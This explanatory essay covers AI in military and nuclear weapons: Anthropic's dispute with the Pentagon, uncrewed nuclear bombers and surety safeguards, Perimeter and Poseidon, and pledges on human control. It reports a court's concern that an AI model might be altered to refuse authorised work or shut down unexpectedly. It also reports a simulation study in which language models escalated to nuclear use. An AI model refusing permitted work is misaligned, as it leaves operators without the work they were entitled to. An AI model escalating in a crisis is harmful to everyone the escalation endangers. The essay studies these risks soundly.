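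### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments argued about a treaty, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set a limit by contract. It loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

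In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms. The company refused, and in March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a military operation fail. A company also answers to its owners and customers, while the secretary of defence answers to an elected president, which is a fair reason to let the Pentagon decide what its weapons do. But no law specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would leave the directive as the main limit on them, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite the directive by itself. A contract term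 is one of the few limits the Pentagon can't change alone, although it can buy from another supplier.

Courts have so far reached different conclusions about Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he made under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and called it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The judges also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work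 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

An air force would share that fear about a bomber's software, so it would want to test a fixed version and know that the supplier could not change it afterwards. But a model like Claude is more likely to help people sort intelligence and propose targets than to fly the aircraft. It is unclear whether this use counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Under the directive, it would not make the bomber an autonomous weapon as long as an operator still selected the targets.

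The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

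## Nuclear weapons and human control

The U.S. Air Force's 2009 Flight Plan warned that nuclear strike by uncrewed aircraft might be "technically feasible" before anyone had developed safeguards for it. The plan called for A10, the headquarters office for nuclear matters, to work out with the combatant commands what role such aircraft should have. It also called for early decisions on ethics and policy, so that the technology would not develop without them.

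By 2014 the planners had reversed the order. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes them as writing that uncrewed nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that the Air Force might not consider it even then. The later wording makes more sense, because a nuclear bomber that its owners can't reliably control endangers them as well as the enemy. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the American bombers, said he wanted people aboard the B-21 particularly because of its nuclear role. The Air Force still plans to fly it with a crew of two. A Russian air force general, by contrast, said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

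### Advising, ordering and delivering

A machine can do three different jobs in a nuclear strike: advise the people who decide whether to launch, order the launch itself, or carry a weapon to the target after people have given the order. Debates about AI and nuclear weapons often confuse these jobs. An uncrewed bomber would only need to do the third.

Nuclear commanders have used computers to inform their decisions for decades. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers fed it reports that matched their leaders' fears, so its results made the leaders more afraid. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real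 attack at 50/50 and correctly reported a malfunction. Better software would not solve the basic problem that nobody has data on what preparations for a surprise nuclear attack look like.

Language models may give dangerous advice for other reasons. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give way, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. These results are a good reason not to rely on a model in a real crisis, but they don't predict what one would recommend, because newer models have surpassed all three and the rules of a game affect how its players behave.

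The simulations are almost irrelevant to delivering a nuclear weapon. Software that flies a bomber sets headings and speeds, and does not need to predict whether a rival will back down. Its dangerous failures would be losing the weapon, missing a recall or releasing the weapon without an order.

### Perimeter and Poseidon

Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", is the best-known example of a machine that might order a nuclear attack. Former Soviet officers described it in interviews in the early 1990s, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that it existed and was operational. The details are less certain because the officers' accounts differ, and some said the Soviet Union never put such a system into service.

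In the usual account, leaders switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors monitor for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to stop arrives within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it gives duty officers in a bunker the authority to launch. They can then fire rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

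If this account is right, people still make the final decision. But they are a few junior officers, cut off from their government, who have just received an automated signal that the country's leaders are probably dead. The officers interviewed said Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out an uncertain warning because they knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

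Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo designed to deliver a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had started. *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026) lists it among the new weapons Russia is developing. Gebara heads A10, the office that the 2009 planners wanted to consult.

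Poseidon's performance and AI's role in the weapon are much less clear. A Russian article suggested that it might use AI to evade enemy forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can choose its own target. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea.

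The torpedo could take two days to arrive, and a war could end in that time. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so a recall might not reach the torpedo, and Russia might have to negotiate a ceasefire with a nuclear strike already on its way. Human control over the launch is therefore not enough for a weapon this slow, even if a person gives the order and the machine carries it out exactly.

### What the crew does for nuclear surety

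Nuclear surety covers the rules and devices that prevent accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon while keeping it usable on a valid order. The political scientist Scott Sagan called the conflict between these aims the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapon must always work when leaders want it to and never when they don't. Improving one often harms the other. For example, an extra lock makes theft less dangerous but can jam.

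For crewed American bombers, nuclear safeguards begin on the ground with the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a crisis, bombers can take off before the president has decided to attack. Under a procedure called positive control, they fly to a holding point and turn back unless they receive an order to continue.

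The order to use a nuclear weapon arrives as a coded message, which two crew members check against secret codes. They also need a code to open the weapon's electronic lock, called a permissive action link. Both crew members must act before the aircraft can release the weapon, and commanders can recall them until the weapon is released.

An uncrewed bomber could reproduce most of this:

| Safeguard | Crewed bomber | Uncrewed bomber |
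|---|---|---|
| Checking the order | Two people compare codes | Software can check a digital signature at least as reliably |
| Coded lock | The crew enter the code | Software can enter it, but a hacker inside the software might steal it |
| Two-person control | Two people aboard must act | Two people on the ground can act if the link works |
| Positive control | The crew turn back without an order | Software can do the same |
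| Recall | The crew receive the message and turn back | Software can do the same if its receiver works |
| Custody in flight | The crew can switch off faulty equipment and choose where to land | Nobody is aboard to do this |

*How an uncrewed bomber could replace the crew's part in nuclear surety.*

Remote two-person control is easy in principle. Suppose the unlocking code is 7305. A computer gives one operator a random number, such as 2914, and gives the other the difference between that number and the code, 4391. Neither number alone reveals the code, but the bomber's computer can add them to recover it. (Sums that pass 9999 start again from zero.) The operators could sit in different states, so a traitor would find it hard to coerce both. They would have to send their numbers during the flight. Sending them before take-off would leave the bomber carrying an unlocked weapon with nobody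 watching it.

Positive control also settles what a nuclear bomber should do if it loses its communications link, a harder question for a conventional bomber. Without a valid order to attack, the aircraft returns to base. An enemy could therefore stop the attack by jamming the link, but a government with missiles in submarines can accept that risk because it could still retaliate.

The main loss from removing the crew of a nuclear-armed bomber would be custody of its weapons. Horowitz and colleagues point out that someone aboard can disable a hacked system or physically cut its power, while nobody can do so on an uncrewed aircraft. Cutting the aircraft's radio links would keep out some hackers but would also make recall impossible, and malicious code could still get in through the computers that mechanics use on the ground. If an uncrewed bomber came down in a hostile country, as the RQ-170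 did in Iran, a coded lock should stop anyone from simply setting off the bomb, but it would not stop them from taking it apart.

In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. The crew flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing. Several people had skipped checks that a computer would have carried out every time. Using software for such routine checks would probably improve surety with or without a crew. The case for keeping a crew rests on unusual situations in which someone has to recognise that something is wrong and physically intervene.

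### One in a billion

American nuclear weapons must meet limits on the risk of accidental detonation that Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set in 1968. The chance of a nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life under normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire.

The first limit is far stricter than the civil rule for airliners, which allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A weapon's 30-year life is about 263,000 hours, so its limit is about one in 263 trillion per hour.

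Engineers rely on several separate barriers because nobody could show this by observing bombs over time. A "strong link" is a switch that stays open until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part that the bomb needs to explode and that fails in a fire before the strong links can fail. If three barriers each fail independently once in 1,000 cases, all three fail together once in a billion.

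An uncrewed bomber could carry the same bomb with the same barriers, so removing the crew need not make an accidental detonation in a crash more likely. But Walske's limit for normal conditions assumes that the weapon has not received its arming signals, so it does not cover the possibility that faulty or hacked flight software sends the correct signals at the wrong time.

To show that the software would wrongly release a weapon on fewer than one mission in a million, the Air Force would need three million missions without an error, by the 3/N rule. A fleet of 100 bombers, each flying 100 missions a year, would take 300 years to fly them.

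Separate barriers could help here too, but software makes it harder to keep them independent. If the same computer checks the order, opens the lock and gives consent to release, one fault could defeat all three barriers. Even if that fault occurred in only one case in 100,000, the combined risk would be 10,000 times higher than one in a billion. A better design would put the lock and the final consent on simple circuits that the flight computer can't operate, and require people on the ground to unlock them. The aircraft could then use complicated navigation software without letting it control the bomb.

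### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the wording varies:

| Commitment | Key words | Does it cover delivery vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not specifically |
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Unclear, because it does not define "executing" |
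| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action | Also unclear |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US law, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Partly, but it does not require a crew |

*The main public commitments on human control.*

The three governments probably used "executing" to mean that people must give the order, pass it on and start the launch. An uncrewed bomber would comply if people did the same for each weapon it released. A broader reading, in which people must also control the flight to the target, would rule out uncrewed bombers, but it would also rule out every ballistic missile, since nobody controls one after launch. All three governments had such missiles when they made the statement, and they kept them.

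The American law comes closer to covering the aircraft itself. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including through "the functionality of weapons systems" and the checking of messages from commanders. A bomber whose software weakened the two-person rule would go against this policy. But the section is only a statement of policy, and it neither bans any particular aircraft nor sets a penalty. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the section's clause on human action with the position Biden had taken with China.

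Promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control have not steadily grown stronger. In February 2023 the United States included such a promise in a draft declaration on military AI, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out. In late 2025 most members of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

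In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule as part of its annual defence bill. It would forbid the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. AI could therefore still help choose an uncrewed bomber's targets, and the bomber could deliver the weapon, as long as a person decided to launch.

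A separate Senate bill, S. 4113, might affect the aircraft more. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. If a person gave the order but AI software on the bomber opened the doors and released the weapon, the software would arguably have executed the launch. Engineers could avoid the problem by using a conventional circuit for those steps.

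Neither proposal was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by then, but the Senate's had reached only the committee stage (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Russia did not join any of the statements in the table. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, would have been a natural place to negotiate a rule on uncrewed bombers, but it expired in February 2026.

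### Patrols that never land

The best argument for uncrewed nuclear bombers is that an enemy can't destroy an aircraft on the ground if it is already in the air. A country whose forces can survive a first strike has less reason to launch in a hurry. Horowitz and colleagues note that crewed B-2 missions had lasted about 40 hours at most, while an uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80. With refuelling, it could stay up for days. (The record for a refuelled aircraft is 64 days, but a Cessna set it in the 1950s with two men aboard.)

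In the 1960s the United States kept crewed, nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously, up to a dozen at a time. In January 1966 one of them collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Two years later another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the Air Force ended the patrols.

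Uncrewed patrols would bring back this risk. A dozen aircraft constantly in the air would fly about 105,000 hours a year. At one loss per 100,000 hours, roughly one nuclear-armed aircraft would crash every year. Even at the loss rate estimated earlier for the C-17, one would crash about every 38 years. The bombs would almost certainly not produce a nuclear explosion, but someone would have to find them and clean up the plutonium, possibly in another country. The patrols would also need tankers day and night. For a country that already has missiles hidden in submarines, the extra protection hardly seems worth it.

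### Signals that an enemy has to read

Leaders can also use bombers to send a message. Gebara told Congress that bombers are the most flexible part of the American nuclear forces because an enemy can see them and commanders can recall them. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026) counted 496 days of deployed bomber operations in the previous year, which he said reassured allies and made adversaries hesitate. An uncrewed bomber could stay near a crisis longer, giving leaders more time to negotiate before they had to withdraw or replace it.

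However, a signal works only if the other side understands it. The enemy can assume that a crewed bomber that keeps flying towards a border is doing so deliberately, but an uncrewed one may have received an order, lost its link or developed a fault. The enemy can't tell which, and has only minutes to respond. The possibility of a fault might persuade a government to wait, but it might also lead it to dismiss a deliberate approach until it is too late to respond. A government could also be tempted to shoot the aircraft down because nobody aboard would be killed. The aircraft's owner might then wonder whether it had just lost part of its nuclear force to a first strike.

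Hacking is another danger. Horowitz and colleagues describe a case in which a third country takes over an uncrewed nuclear aircraft and uses it to start a war between two others. They consider this unlikely, and coded locks that the flight computer can't open would make it even harder. But hackers could cause a crisis without detonating anything, by steering a nuclear-armed aircraft across a border.

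### Pressure on weaker nuclear states

Countries that fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike have the strongest reason to accept these risks. Horowitz and colleagues expect them to be more willing to automate warning, launch or delivery than the United States, which is confident it can retaliate. Uncrewed nuclear aircraft might look like a cheap alternative to submarines, though cheap aircraft would be easier to shoot down. A government that fears a coup might also favor them, because it would have to trust fewer officers.

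Positive control is a weakness for a country that fears losing its headquarters in an attack. If its bombers turn back whenever they lose contact, an enemy that destroys the headquarters also stops the retaliation. Its leaders might therefore program the bombers to attack unless they receive an order to stop. The bombers could then start a war by carrying out a nuclear strike that no person had ordered, simply because a broken radio kept them from receiving the stop order.

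In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons were leaving the American president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need a similar automated system to retaliate. The shortage of time is real, but such a system would have to recognise a kind of attack that nobody has ever seen. Submarines are a safer answer because they can survive a first strike, which allows a president to wait before responding.

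Automated retaliation might also make threats more believable, since a leader can't back out once the machine is on. Horowitz and colleagues doubted that a government could prove it had installed such a system, because an enemy can't see what software will do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments in which British members of parliament and the public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia. Automated nuclear threats seemed more credible to them and could make them more willing to back down. This is worrying because it gives an aggressor a reason to automate. But the participants read about the system in a scenario, whereas a real government would first have to be convinced that it existed.

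Conventional uncrewed bombers could create the same pressure. Some Chinese DF-26 missiles carry conventional warheads and others can carry nuclear ones, on launchers that look alike. A bomber sent to hunt the conventional launchers could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and China's leaders might think it was trying to disarm them. Horowitz and colleagues argue that finding every mobile launcher would be extremely hard. But leaders who believe an enemy can do it may disperse their weapons, let local commanders launch them or decide to fire on warning. Gebara says that China is already moving towards launching on warning. To limit this danger, an air force could bar its uncrewed bombers from choosing mobile missile launchers as targets on their own.
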